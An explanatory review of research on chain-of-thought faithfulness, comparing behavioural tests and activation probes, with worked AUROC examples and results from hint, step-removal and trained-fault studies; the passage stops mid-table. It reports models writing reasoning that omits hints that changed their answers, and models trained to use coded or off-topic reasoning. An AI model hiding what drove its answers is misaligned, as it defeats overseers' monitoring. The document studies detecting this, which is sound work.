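# Can a model's internals show whether its chain of thought is faithful when behavioural tests cannot?

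## What is being claimed, and what do the terms mean?

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Before it answers, it can write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought. A single instance of this text is called a trace. A prompt such as "think step by step" is enough to produce one, and developers now train "reasoning models" to write long traces by default. The steps often improve the answer. They also look like a record of how the model reached it, so they appeal to anyone who has to check the model's work. A chain of thought is faithful if that record is accurate. Researchers first studied faithfulness by experimenting on the text, and more recently by examining the numbers inside the model while it writes.

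In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, a multiple-choice algebra word problem from the AQuA-RAT dataset. The model answered E, which was wrong. They then asked again, adding a sentence in which the user guessed B but was not sure. This time the model wrote a coherent derivation of B, the correct answer, and never mentioned the user's guess. The text alone doesn't show whether the model reached B by solving the problem or by following the guess.

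The model might even have solved the problem without relying on the hint. Models sample their tokens with some randomness, so a wrong answer on one attempt does not show that a problem is beyond them. Angdembay and colleagues took the problems on which a hint had turned a wrong answer into a right one and gave them to Llama again without the hint. Llama solved 59% of them with one new attempt at each. They therefore claim only that the sampled answer changed when the hint was there and that the trace does not mention the hint (a hint-induced flip). The text cannot settle whether the model started from B and wrote towards it, so saying that it did is an inference.

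### Faithful, plausible, correct, useful

A chain of thought is faithful when the reasoning it states reflects the process that produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. A convincing explanation that misdescribes the model may be the worst outcome, since the judge will act on it. They also conclude that people cannot rate faithfulness by reading an explanation, which is a problem for much later work. Anyone who understood the model well enough to do that would not need the explanation, so readers' ratings measure plausibility.

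Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. If a model makes an arithmetic error in its third line, carries it forward and reaches a wrong answer, its trace is still faithful. The derivation of B may be unfaithful even if every line is correct. Barez, Wu and colleagues use a broader definition in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They require that the steps be sound, that the answer depend on them (if negating a step leaves the answer unchanged, the step was irrelevant), and that they disclose everything that mattered. The trace with the arithmetic error fails the first requirement. The narrower definition is better suited to comparing internal and behavioural tests, because under the broader one a detector that only spots wrong answers would seem to detect unfaithfulness.

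Faithfulness also comes in degrees. A few hundred words cannot reproduce the arithmetic inside a neural network, and Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that a strictly faithful explanation would ever be found. Most experiments still need a yes-or-no label for each trace, and the cut-off is partly the experimenter's choice.

A trace's usefulness for monitoring is distinct from its faithfulness. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor as an automated system that reads a model's traces and flags suspicious ones. A trace can be incomplete and still serve that purpose. If it contains the words "Let's hack", the monitor can flag it, whatever else is missing. A trace can also report the computation accurately when the monitor is not competent to judge it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li,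 Ma and colleagues, 2026) treats faithfulness as a relation between computation and trace, and monitorability as a relation between the trace and a particular monitor's verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users who see the highlights will do better at their task, even though the highlights reflect nothing about how the model decided.

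### Behavioural and internal tests

Post-hoc reasoning is reasoning that a model writes to support an answer it had settled on before it began reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) calls such an answer "pre-committed". It is natural to suspect that the derivation of B is post-hoc, and there are two ways to investigate this.

A behavioural test uses only the model's inputs and outputs, including output probabilities. Such tests date back to 2023, when Turpin and colleagues planted biasing cues in prompts and Lanham and colleagues cut or corrupted the chain of thought to see whether the answer changed. Some behavioural tests compute a metric by a fixed procedure, such as deleting each reasoning step in turn and averaging the change in the answer's probability. Others use a second language model, called a text judge, to rate the chain of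 thought.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests which edit the input and compare the outputs measure self-consistency (whether a model's outputs fit together), not faithfulness. A faithful model should pass, but passing is weak evidence of faithfulness, because one computation could produce the answer and a different one the explanation while the outputs agree. In their view, nobody can judge faithfulness without examining the model's internals. They caution that even then, it is unclear how much the two computations may differ before the explanation stops counting as faithful.

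An internal test reads or alters the model's activations. To see what that involves, one needs a rough picture of the machinery. For each token position the model keeps one long vector of numbers, and a stack of layers updates it in order. Every layer has two parts. Attention reads the vectors at the current and earlier positions; a feed-forward network works on the current position alone. Both add their results to the vector instead of replacing it, so the update at layer ℓ, following *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), is

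h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ).

This running total is the residual stream. In most of the studies relevant here, an activation is the value of this stream at one layer and one position. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, has 32 layers and 2,560 numbers per vector. A 200-token trace therefore involves 6,400 activations, or about 16 million numbers, none of which are visible in the trace.

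The layout also explains why a trace can contribute to the answer. Within a position, information moves only upwards through the layers. A result from a high layer can get back to a low layer only through the token that the model writes. Korbak and colleagues infer that any sufficiently long chain of serial steps has to pass through the text, so on hard enough problems the model must use its trace as working memory. On easy problems, a single pass through the layers may be enough to produce the answer, which makes post-hoc reasoning possible.

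### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. Researchers keep it small because a powerful classifier might compute the property itself from other information in the activations, and the aim is to find out whether the model has already computed it.

Cox and colleagues build theirs in about the simplest way there is. They run a model on 500 training questions with yes-or-no answers and save the activation at one layer, at the last token before the reasoning starts. They average the activations from questions where the model ended up answering yes, average those where it ended up answering no, and subtract:

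w = mean(yes) − mean(no).

The vector w is a direction in activation space. The probe's score for a new question is the cosine of the angle between that question's activation and w, so a higher score means the activation is more like those from the yes cases.

Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of thousands. If the yes cases average (3, 1) and the no cases average (1, 2), subtracting the second average from the first gives w = (2, −1). A new activation of (2.5, 1) has a cosine of 0.66 with w, and one of (1, 3) has a cosine of −0.14, so the probe ranks the first as more likely to be a yes.

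A probe's score on its training questions means very little, because a linear classifier can usually find a direction that fits even random labels when each activation has thousands of numbers and there are only a few hundred examples. Researchers therefore test the probe on held-out data, examples not used to build it. Cox and colleagues used another 500 questions. If the probe succeeds on the held-out data, the property is decodable at that layer and position.

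The meaning of a probe's accuracy depends on which property its labels describe. Cox and colleagues label each activation with the answer the model eventually gives, and a probe trained on these labels can show when that answer becomes readable from the activations. Other researchers label whole traces as faithful or unfaithful and train the probe to tell them apart. Both kinds of study report a "probe accuracy" on chain-of-thought activations, so readers can easily mistake one kind of result for the other.

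### What a score of 0.5 means

The usual score for a detector is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the detector gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose a detector rates five traces for unfaithfulness. The two unfaithful traces get 0.8 and 0.4, and the three faithful ones get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each unfaithful trace with each faithful one gives six pairs. The unfaithful trace has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

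| | Faithful, 0.6 | Faithful, 0.3 | Faithful, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unfaithful, 0.8** | right order | right order | right order |
| **Unfaithful, 0.4** | wrong order | right order | right order |

Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A tie would count as half a pair. Perfect sorting gives 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average. If a detector's AUROC is well below 0.5, its scores carry real information but rank the cases in reverse. Reversing the order of these five scores, for example, would give an AUROC of 0.17.

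A score of 0.83 on only five traces is weak evidence. There are ten ways to place two unfaithful traces in a ranking of five, and two of them give 5/6 (0.83) or better, so a detector that assigned scores at random would do this well one time in five.

This is why an AUROC needs a confidence interval. Angdembay and colleagues compute theirs with a bootstrap. They resample the traces with replacement, recalculate the AUROC, repeat this 2,000 times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. A detector is "at chance" when that range includes 0.5. With probes, a researcher who tries every layer and reports the best one will get an AUROC above 0.5 even on pure noise. To account for this, Angdembay and colleagues shuffle the labels many times, take the best layer in each shuffle, and count how often its AUROC is at least as high as the best one from the real data.

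A result "at chance" does not show that a signal is absent. For example, a hypothetical detector with an AUROC of 0.54 and an interval from 0.45 to 0.63 could have no signal, or a modest one that a larger sample would have confirmed. Angdembay and colleagues describe such results as "not detected" rather than "absent". Probe results need the same care, because a linear probe at one layer can miss information that sits at another layer, at another position, or in a form that no single direction captures.

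### The argument in four premises

The case for internals over behaviour is rarely set out in full. It seems to need four premises.

1. The same text and the same answer can come from different processes.
2. Those processes differ in when the answer forms.
3. Activations represent that timing, and a probe can read it.
4. The timing bears on whether the trace is faithful.

Two different processes can produce identical text, as the derivation of B suggests. Behavioural tests also edit the prompt, delete steps and rerun the model, so internals have an advantage in principle only if the two processes respond alike to all of those interventions too. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) states this point as a theorem. It defines a behavioural detector as a function applied to the list of a model's responses under a fixed set of interventions. If a faithful mechanism and one whose stated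 steps play no part in the answer produce the same list, the detector gives both the same score, and more data from the same interventions would not help. The theorem leaves open how often such pairs occur in real models and whether a richer set of interventions would separate them. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the older literature rests on the opposite assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The evidence to look for is a set of traces that an experimenter has deliberately given different origins, for example with hints, and on which behavioural tests still score at chance.

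The premise about timing is less secure. A model that takes B from the hint has its answer before the first step, while a model that solves the problem may have none until close to the end. But a hint could also act partway through, by tipping one doubtful step towards B. The trace would then omit the hint's influence even though the model had no answer at the start. Researchers can find when the model settles on an answer by forced answering, which means cutting the reasoning off at successive points, making the model answer at once, and noting when its answer stops changing. This is a behavioural test. If it locates that point as well as a probe does, the probe may take less compute, but it has not shown anything that behavioural tests cannot.

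To test whether activations show when a model settles on its answer, researchers need to train probes at successive positions, score them on held-out traces, and compare the results with those of a classifier that sees only the question. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) warn in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that a high score does not necessarily show that the model has settled on an answer, because the probe may be detecting the option the model is about to name next rather than the one it will end on. The model also may not use the information that a probe can decode. Li and colleagues address this in their definition of faithfulness, which requires that the activations encode a step's content and that this encoding contribute causally to the output. Only interventions on the activations can test the causal requirement.

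The step from timing to faithfulness seems the most open to challenge of the four. Someone who sees at a glance that 15% of 80 is 12 can still write out the working sincerely, so an early answer is compatible with an accurate trace. To test this step, researchers need traces whose faithfulness is known from something other than timing, so that they can check whether the traces with early answers are the unfaithful ones. Such labels are hard to get because nobody can observe faithfulness directly. Mohammad and colleagues name two substitutes. An experimenter can plant a cue that decides the answer and keep the traces that don't mention it, or experts can audit traces by hand. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection applies to the audit, since the expert may be judging plausibility rather than faithfulness. Planted cues avoid that objection, but the traces they produce may differ from unfaithful traces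 that arise unprompted.

A more direct method does not depend on when the answer forms. A researcher can train a probe on traces labelled faithful or unfaithful and test whether it classifies new ones correctly. This requires good labels and the assumption that different processes can produce the same text. However, a successful probe does not reveal what it detects, which could be an early answer, a hard question or a difference in style. Most studies use either this method or the one based on timing. In studies of timing, an answer that is readable at the first token does not make the trace that follows unfaithful.

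## When do behavioural tests fall to chance, and why?

The argument for internals depends on there being traces where behavioural tests fail, so it matters which tests fail and where. Some tests edit the trace and check whether the answer changes. Others plant a cue in the question and check whether the trace mentions it. On one set of human-labelled traces, metrics based on editing the trace scored at chance when the answer was incorrect and ranked traces in the wrong order when the answer was correct. A text judge scored above chance in both cases.

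### Cutting and corrupting the trace

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a 175-billion-parameter assistant model eight sets of multiple-choice questions, ranging from grade-school science to algebra. They sampled 100 reasoning traces per question, most three to six sentences long, and altered them in several ways.

Their early-answering test is a form of forced answering that cuts the trace before the first sentence and after each sentence. They counted how often the answer matched the one the model gave with the whole trace. If the model gives the same answer with no reasoning, the reasoning probably didn't produce it. Their summary figure for a task is roughly the share of cuts at which the answer differs from the final one. It was 0.44 on AQuA, the algebra problems, and 0.02 on the easier of two sets of science questions.

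Their other main test inserts a mistake into the trace. In one of the algebra questions, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The original trace multiplies the two figures and correctly gets 7.2%. Another language model rewrote one sentence so that 24% became 20%. The first model continued from that sentence and calculated 6%, which was not among the options, then chose 4.67%. The answer followed the corrupted text, so the model was using it. The summary figures for this test were 0.52 on AQuA and 0.07 on the easy science questions, and the eight tasks ranked in almost the same order as before.

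That order depends a lot on how well the model did without reasoning. It answered 96% of the easy science questions correctly with or without a trace, but only 28% of the AQuA problems without one. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil-service exam, it scored only 42% without a trace. Reasoning raised that by just one percentage point, yet the answers depended on the trace more than they did on any other task except AQuA. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies on its trace when it can't do the task otherwise, and they found that smaller models often relied on theirs more than larger ones did.

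They also did not equate an answer's dependence on the reasoning with faithfulness. In their account, post-hoc reasoning can be faithful, and reasoning can affect the answer but misdescribe how it did so. Each test rules out one way the reasoning could be unfaithful.

Step removal, a later variant, deletes one step at a time and averages the changes in the answer's probability. As Angdembay and colleagues write it, for a trace with T steps and final answer a,

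score = (1/T) × Σ |P(a | whole trace) − P(a | trace without step i)|,

where the sum runs over all steps i from 1 to T. A high score means that the answer depends on many of the stated steps, and the rationale for the metric treats this as a sign of faithfulness.

### Planting a hint

Hint tests add a hint to the question and leave the trace unedited, as in the algebra problem where Llama's answer changed from E to B. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced the switch, and the experimenter checks whether the trace mentions it. Researchers dispute whether omitting the hint always makes a trace unfaithful. Turpin and colleagues planted cues, including an answer suggested by a supposed expert, that changed the models' answers but did not appear in the traces.

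Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied the test to two reasoning models. Averaged across the types of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model, 39% of the time. One class of hints gave the answer and included a statement that the model had obtained it improperly, for example through unauthorised access. Claude mentioned these hints 41% of the time, above its average, and R1 mentioned them 19% of the time, below its average.

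Later results vary much more. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When a hint had changed their answer, the models acknowledged it at rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than size did. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only about 28.6% of the answers they wrote for the user.

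Newer models appear more open about hints, but part of the difference comes from how researchers decide what counts as a mention. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compares three classifiers on the same 10,276 traces, all from cases where a model had switched to the hinted answer. The first, a set of 38 text patterns, found an acknowledgment in 74.4% of the traces. The second added a panel of three language models that voted on the traces the patterns had missed, which raised the figure to 82.6%. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, was asked whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, and its figure was 69.7%.

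The gap was widest for sycophancy hints, in which somebody suggests an answer. The patterns and panel together counted 97.3% of those traces as acknowledging the hint, and Sonnet counted 53.9%. In 883 cases only Sonnet judged the hint unacknowledged, and in two cases only the patterns and panel did. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.06 for these hints. The patterns detect a mention of the hint, whereas Sonnet was checking for dependence on it. A trace can say that a professor suggested B and then derive B as if the suggestion had played no part.

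The choice of classifier also changed how the models ranked. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B came first under the patterns and panel but seventh under Sonnet, while AI2's OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. DeepSeek-R1's rates were 94.8% and 74.8%, compared with the 39% Anthropic reported using a different prompt and a different version of the model. Young does not claim that any of the classifiers is right. A single mention rate is therefore weak evidence of how faithful a model is, and comparing rates from studies that used different classifiers is even less reliable.

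Hint tests also apply only to traces where someone planted a hint and the model followed it. The model followed the hint in about a third of the 29,880 hinted runs behind these comparisons. To find out whether a test can tell which ordinary traces are faithful, researchers need labels for traces without planted hints.

### Human labels for individual traces

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out to provide such labels in *FaithCoT-Bench*. They collected traces from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The questions came from LogiQA, AQuA, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and the biomedical part of Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions). Two experts in language-model reasoning labelled each trace separately, discussed those they disagreed on or were unsure about, and then checked each other's work. They discarded the traces on which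 they never agreed. Their final kappa was between 0.81 and 0.97, depending on the domain, but it measures agreement after the discussions, so it is weak evidence of how often two people would agree independently.

A model's true reasoning process is hidden, so Shen and colleagues' annotators looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness. They classed about 42% of the unfaithful traces as post-hoc reasoning and about 58% as "spurious reasoning chains", whose steps look coherent but lack a real connection to the question or the answer. Skipped steps were the most common sign, at 24%, followed by selective explanation at 20%.

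Jacovi and Goldberg's objection that readers judge plausibility rather than faithfulness applies to these labels. The larger category also doesn't fit the narrow definition of faithfulness well, since a model can reason badly and report its bad reasoning accurately. Still, these are the best available labels of their kind, and Angdembay and colleagues knew of no other benchmark in which experts had labelled individual traces for faithfulness.

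Before using the labels, Angdembay and colleagues found that the documentation had swapped the codes for correct and incorrect answers. Each trace has a code that shows both whether the answer was correct and whether the trace was faithful, so anyone who relied on the documentation would have mistaken traces with correct answers for traces with incorrect ones, and vice versa. They checked the codes against the answers stored in the data and the accuracy figures published by the benchmark's creators. The stored answers matched the reverse of the documented meaning almost without exception. Someone reported the problem on the project's public issue tracker on 9 July 2026, and the maintainers corrected the documentation on 27 July. The error did not affect the labels themselves.

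With the codes read correctly, the 1,303 traces in the audit break down as follows.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer** | 682 | 107 |
| **Incorrect answer** | 281 | 233 |

In the current version of the data, 69% of the unfaithful traces end in a wrong answer, compared with 29% of the faithful ones. The first figure was 52% in the earlier version, for which Shen and colleagues published counts. That version covered 1,183 traces, including 204 unfaithful traces with wrong answers and 185 with correct ones, a number that has since fallen to 107. The earlier labels are not public, so nobody can rerun the audit on them.

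### Right answers and wrong answers

If wrong answers and unfaithful traces tend to go together, a test can appear to detect unfaithfulness when it mostly detects error. To measure how well error alone predicts unfaithfulness, Angdembay and colleagues scored each trace 1 if its answer was wrong and 0 if it was right. This reached an AUROC of 0.696, which gives a baseline for the real tests, although an auditor couldn't use this method without the answer key.

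Besides step removal, they computed what they call prefix instability. It uses the probabilities p(t) that the model assigns to the answer options after reading the first t steps of a trace:

instability = (1/(T−1)) × Σ ‖p(t) − p(t−1)‖,

where the sum runs from t = 2 to T and the double bars stand for adding up the absolute changes across all options. If a step moves two options from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.3, it contributes 0.4. They also used a small language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from others, and counted the steps that did not follow from the question and the earlier steps. Other metrics mapped which steps served as premises for which. For the text judge they prompted GPT-4o-mini to rate each trace from 0 to 100 for unfaithfulness. It saw the question, the options and the whole response, but not the correct answer.

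None of the metrics clearly beat the wrong-answer baseline on the full mixture of traces. The judge did, scoring 0.782 against the baseline's 0.703 on the full labelled set. Angdembay and colleagues then separated the traces by whether the answer was right, so that detecting wrong answers could no longer raise a score.

| Test | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Step removal, reversed | 0.667 (0.592 to 0.736) | 0.530 (0.462 to 0.598) |
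| Prefix instability, reversed | 0.659 (0.588 to 0.730) | 0.481 (0.408 to 0.549) |
| Unsupported steps | 0.626 (0.556 to 0.696) | 0.541 (0.476 to 0.608) |
| Number of steps | 0.622 (0.552 to 0.691) | 0.547 (0.480 to 0.615) |
| Text judge | 0.830 (0.786 to 0.872) | 0.679 (0.633 to 0.721) |

The ranges are 95% intervals. The judge's row covers all 1,303 traces. The other rows cover the 633 traces, all from Llama and Qwen, for which every metric was available. "Reversed" means that the metric separates faithful from unfaithful traces only if a high score counts as a sign of unfaithfulness, which is the opposite of the metric's rationale.

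On correct answers, step removal, prefix instability and the number of unsupported steps score 0.63 to 0.67. The number of unsupported steps seems to mostly measure length, since the total number of steps does about as well and the proportion of unsupported steps, which accounts for length, is at chance. Step removal and prefix instability remain informative after a correction for length.

On incorrect answers, none of the metrics does detectably better than chance. This result makes internals look necessary, but it is easy to overstate. The interval for step removal runs up to 0.598, so there could be a modest signal. The interval for unsupported steps is narrower, from 0.470 to 0.567, because the sample is larger and includes all four models. A metric can also do significantly better than chance on correct answers but not on incorrect ones without a significant difference between the two.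 That difference is significant for step removal and prefix instability, but not for unsupported steps.

The judge's AUROC drops by about 0.15 on incorrect answers but stays well above the chance level of 0.5. The pooled figure of 0.679 slightly overstates its performance, because it partly reflects differences between models and domains. Within single models the judge scored between 0.60 and 0.66, and it scored 0.635 on the 270 wrong-answer traces that the metrics also covered. Its performance also varied by subject. It scored 0.880 on incorrect AQuA answers, perhaps because a step that doesn't follow is easy to see in algebra, but only 0.604 on incorrect TruthfulQA answers.

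These results come from one small judge, GPT-4o-mini, with one fixed prompt. The model is old by now, and a stronger judge might do better. But the annotators also worked from the text, so a judge that reads the same text has an advantage that might not carry over to labels from another source. A probe that beats the metrics on these traces has therefore beaten only the weaker behavioural tests, and it also has to be compared with a good text judge.

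### Why step removal points the wrong way

When high scores are taken as a sign of faithfulness, as intended, step removal has an AUROC of 0.349 on the mixed traces (interval 0.305 to 0.389) and 0.333 on correct answers.

Angdembay and colleagues think that the metric measures how much the answer depends on the reasoning trace. A model that can solve a problem can work out the answer again when a step is removed, but if it can't solve the problem, its answer may depend entirely on the trace.

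Suppose a train travels 180 km in three hours and then 80 km in two hours, and a question asks for its average speed. A model that solves such problems easily writes four steps: the distance is 260 km, the time is five hours, 260 divided by 5 is 52, so the answer is C. If someone deletes the step about the time, the model can still add three and two from the question.

Suppose a hint suggests D on a harder question, one the model usually gets wrong. The model writes four plausible steps that end in D without mentioning the hint. The experimenter then removes the hint from the prompt and scores this trace, so the model sees only the question, the options and whatever remains of the four steps. The probabilities might look like this.

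| | Train problem: P(C) | Change | Hinted problem: P(D) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace | 0.98 | | 0.95 | |
| Without step 1 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Without step 2 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Without step 3 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Without step 4 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| **Score (average change)** | | **0.035** | | **0.50** |

The trace that reports a real solution scores 0.035 and the one written towards a hint scores 0.50, so the metric ranks them in the wrong order. The benchmark averages are also in the wrong order, but closer together. Among traces with correct answers, the faithful ones average 0.230 and the unfaithful ones 0.405. Among traces with wrong answers, the averages are 0.371 and 0.397, so the metric barely separates them. This may be because a model that gets a problem wrong can't reliably reach the same answer again, whether or not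 it reasoned honestly, but nobody has tested that directly.

The explanation doesn't cover every kind of post-hoc reasoning. If a model would answer D without any reasoning, deleting steps won't change its answer, so the score will be low, as the metric's designers intended. A post-hoc trace scores high only if the model can't recover the answer once part of the text is gone, for instance because the answer came from a hint that the scoring prompt leaves out. The reversal in the benchmark suggests that the model can't recover the answer in many of its post-hoc traces, but the labels don't record where the answers came from.

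Angdembay and colleagues found the same reversal on traces that needed no annotator. They compared hint-induced flips with traces from problems the model had solved unaided. All of these traces ended in correct answers. On the multiple-choice algebra problems, step removal used as intended scored 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. They caution that the model can solve the unaided problems, so deletions should matter little there. The result therefore supports their explanation of the reversal more than it provides independent evidence about faithfulness.

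The score of 0.251 also complicates the case for internals, because it shows that a behavioural metric can distinguish traces to which an experimenter has given different origins. Reversing the metric's sign turns 0.251 into 0.749. An auditor would need labelled examples to know that the sign should be reversed, but a probe needs labelled examples too. On this evidence, planted hints don't produce the indistinguishable traces that the case for internals requires, at least for Qwen.

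Because of this reversal, step removal can mislead anyone who uses it as a substitute for human labels. Angdembay and colleagues found one signal that correlated with step-removal scores at 0.87 but did no better than chance against the annotators' labels. They also cite a concurrent evaluation by Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, in which related metrics scored below chance against ground truth that the experimenters had constructed.

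### Could the annotators have caused the pattern?

The annotators could probably see whether each answer was right. If wrong answers made them more suspicious of the reasoning, that suspicion would partly explain both the concentration of unfaithful traces on wrong answers and the 0.696 baseline. Angdembay and colleagues raise this objection, accept much of it, and limit their claim about where unfaithfulness concentrates to this benchmark.

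The paper has a stronger defence against the objection that the difference between correct and incorrect answers is an annotation artefact. The benchmark has a separate yes-or-no label for unfaithfulness that does not mention correctness, and the results barely change when that label replaces the combined code. The reversal of step removal also appears on the hint traces, where no annotator was involved and every answer was correct. An annotation artefact would also not obviously explain why the metrics fail on wrong answers when a probe succeeds on them in one model.

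The reply about the separate label seems weak because the same benchmark supplies both labels and they agree on 95.7% of traces, so a bias in one would very likely be in the other. The hint traces are better evidence for the reversal, but they include no wrong answers, so they can't help explain the failure on those. Noisy labels could explain it. If the annotators found it harder to tell whether a wrong answer had been reached honestly, their labels would be noisier there, and every test would move towards 0.5. The judge also does worse on the wrong answers, which is as consistent with noisy labels as with any explanation based on what metrics can detect. It still finds some signal there, so the labels aren't pure noise, but how noisy they are is unknown.

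### When damage to the format changes the answer

Tests that edit the trace also assume that the answer changes because the model no longer has the information in the missing text. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, checked this with Qwen3-8B on a task where the model reads part of a group conversation and decides whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. With its reasoning switched off, the model chooses to speak almost every time, including at 98.9% of the moments when it should stay silent.

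Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 27.7% of the decisions, but replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. The first figure therefore does not by itself show that the decisions depend much on what the model had written. Most of the changes were towards speaking, which is what the model does without reasoning. Mendi and Bent conclude that disturbing the format pushes the model back to that default, whatever the text contains.

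The gap between the two figures, 12.6 percentage points, is their estimate of how much the content of the reasoning contributes. Half of the real reasoning keeps the model closer to its original decision than filler does, and this effect is statistically solid for the original model. When they trained the model further to make accurate decisions, the gap ranged from −7.0 to +11.0 points across three runs differing only in random seed. A single measurement can therefore mislead even with the filler control.

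They also found a case in which metrics based on probabilities stop working. The model put a probability close to 1 on its decision whether its reasoning was present, absent or corrupted. Every difference in the step-removal formula would then be close to zero, and real reasoning would score the same as reasoning known to be post-hoc. These results come from one task with two possible actions and mainly from one model, so they don't establish how common the problem is. They do give a reason to include a filler condition in any test that cuts or deletes text, since an answer may change after a deletion only because the model rarely sees traces with missing text.

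### Models trained to reason badly

Simple behavioural metrics sometimes work. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) trained versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think to have known faults, so that they could check their metrics against those faults rather than human judgement. They gave one version the correct answer in the prompt and trained it to write out the usual reasoning anyway, so its reasoning was post-hoc by design. Another learned to write its reasoning in a fixed code that replaced numbers and key terms with other words. A third learned to write about an unrelated problem before giving the right answer. A healthy version trained on the original reasoning served as the control. Each version had 5,000 training examples for each of three tasks, such as counting the business days between two dates.

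Their metrics compare the log-probability of the model's answer before and after a change to the trace. The one they call necessity removes the reasoning:

necessity = (log p(with) − log p(without)) / −(log p(with) + log p(without)).

Necessity is 0.91 if the answer has probability 0.9 with the reasoning and 0.1 without it, and 0 if the probability is 0.9 either way. A similar formula compares the original trace with a paraphrase, which should lower the answer's probability if the model relies on a code in the trace's wording. A third metric replaces the trace with reasoning about an unrelated task, which should make little difference if the model ignores the trace's content.

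As training went on, each metric moved away from its starting value in the model with the fault it was meant to catch. Necessity picked out the post-hoc model, paraphrasing picked out the coded one, and swapping picked out the one that wrote about something else. But on one task the effect of paraphrasing was clearest early in training and then faded, and the coded and off-topic models were hard to train without losing accuracy. Liu and colleagues compared whole models by their average scores over many questions, so the study doesn't show how well the metrics would sort individual traces, which is what the audit measured.

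The success with post-hoc reasoning depends on two features of the design. When Liu and colleagues removed the reasoning from the post-hoc model, they left the correct answer in its prompt. The model could simply repeat that answer, so low necessity was almost guaranteed. They had also chosen tasks that a small model solved less than 20% of the time without reasoning and more than 90% of the time with it. An honest model would rarely reach the answer once its reasoning was removed, so it would show high necessity.

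Both conditions are reversed in the hint experiment by Angdembay and colleagues. The honest traces come from problems the model had already solved, and the scoring procedure shows the model the question, the options and the reasoning, but no hint. The same kind of test, which deletes text and checks the effect on the answer, then gives the opposite ranking. An auditor can find out whether a model needs its reasoning by asking for an answer without any. It is much harder to tell whether the answer to an ordinary question came from some cue, and whether that cue is still in the prompt when the test is rerun.

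## Is the answer readable before any reasoning is written?

If a model settles on its answer before it starts reasoning, a probe might find that answer in the activations. A very simple probe can predict the eventual answer almost perfectly before any reasoning is written when the questions are yes-or-no ones about facts and social conventions, but similar probes find little or nothing when a problem needs two or more dependent calculations. Even a near-perfect prediction doesn't show that the model has settled on its answer.

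### Yes-or-no questions

Cox and colleagues tested five small instruction-tuned models on four tasks. The models were Google's Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. In Anachronisms, the model judges whether a sentence mixes up historical periods, such as one in which Ralph speaks into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. In Sports Understanding, it judges whether a sentence like "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" is plausible. In Social Chemistry, it judges whether an action is socially acceptable. In Logical Deduction, it reads a description of the order of three objects and judges whether a statement fits the description.

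Each prompt contains four worked examples and ends with "Let's think step by step:". Cox and colleagues built a difference-of-means probe, as described earlier, at each layer. Each probe uses the activation at that last colon, where the model has processed the whole question but written nothing.

The model sees yes and no as options A and B in random order, and the probe's labels record whether it chose yes or no, regardless of the letter. Without the shuffling, a probe could score well by detecting the model's preference for one letter.

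| Model | Anachronisms | Social Chemistry | Sports Understanding | Logical Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.924 | 0.688 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.956 | 0.878 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.808 | 0.707 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.903 | 0.690 |
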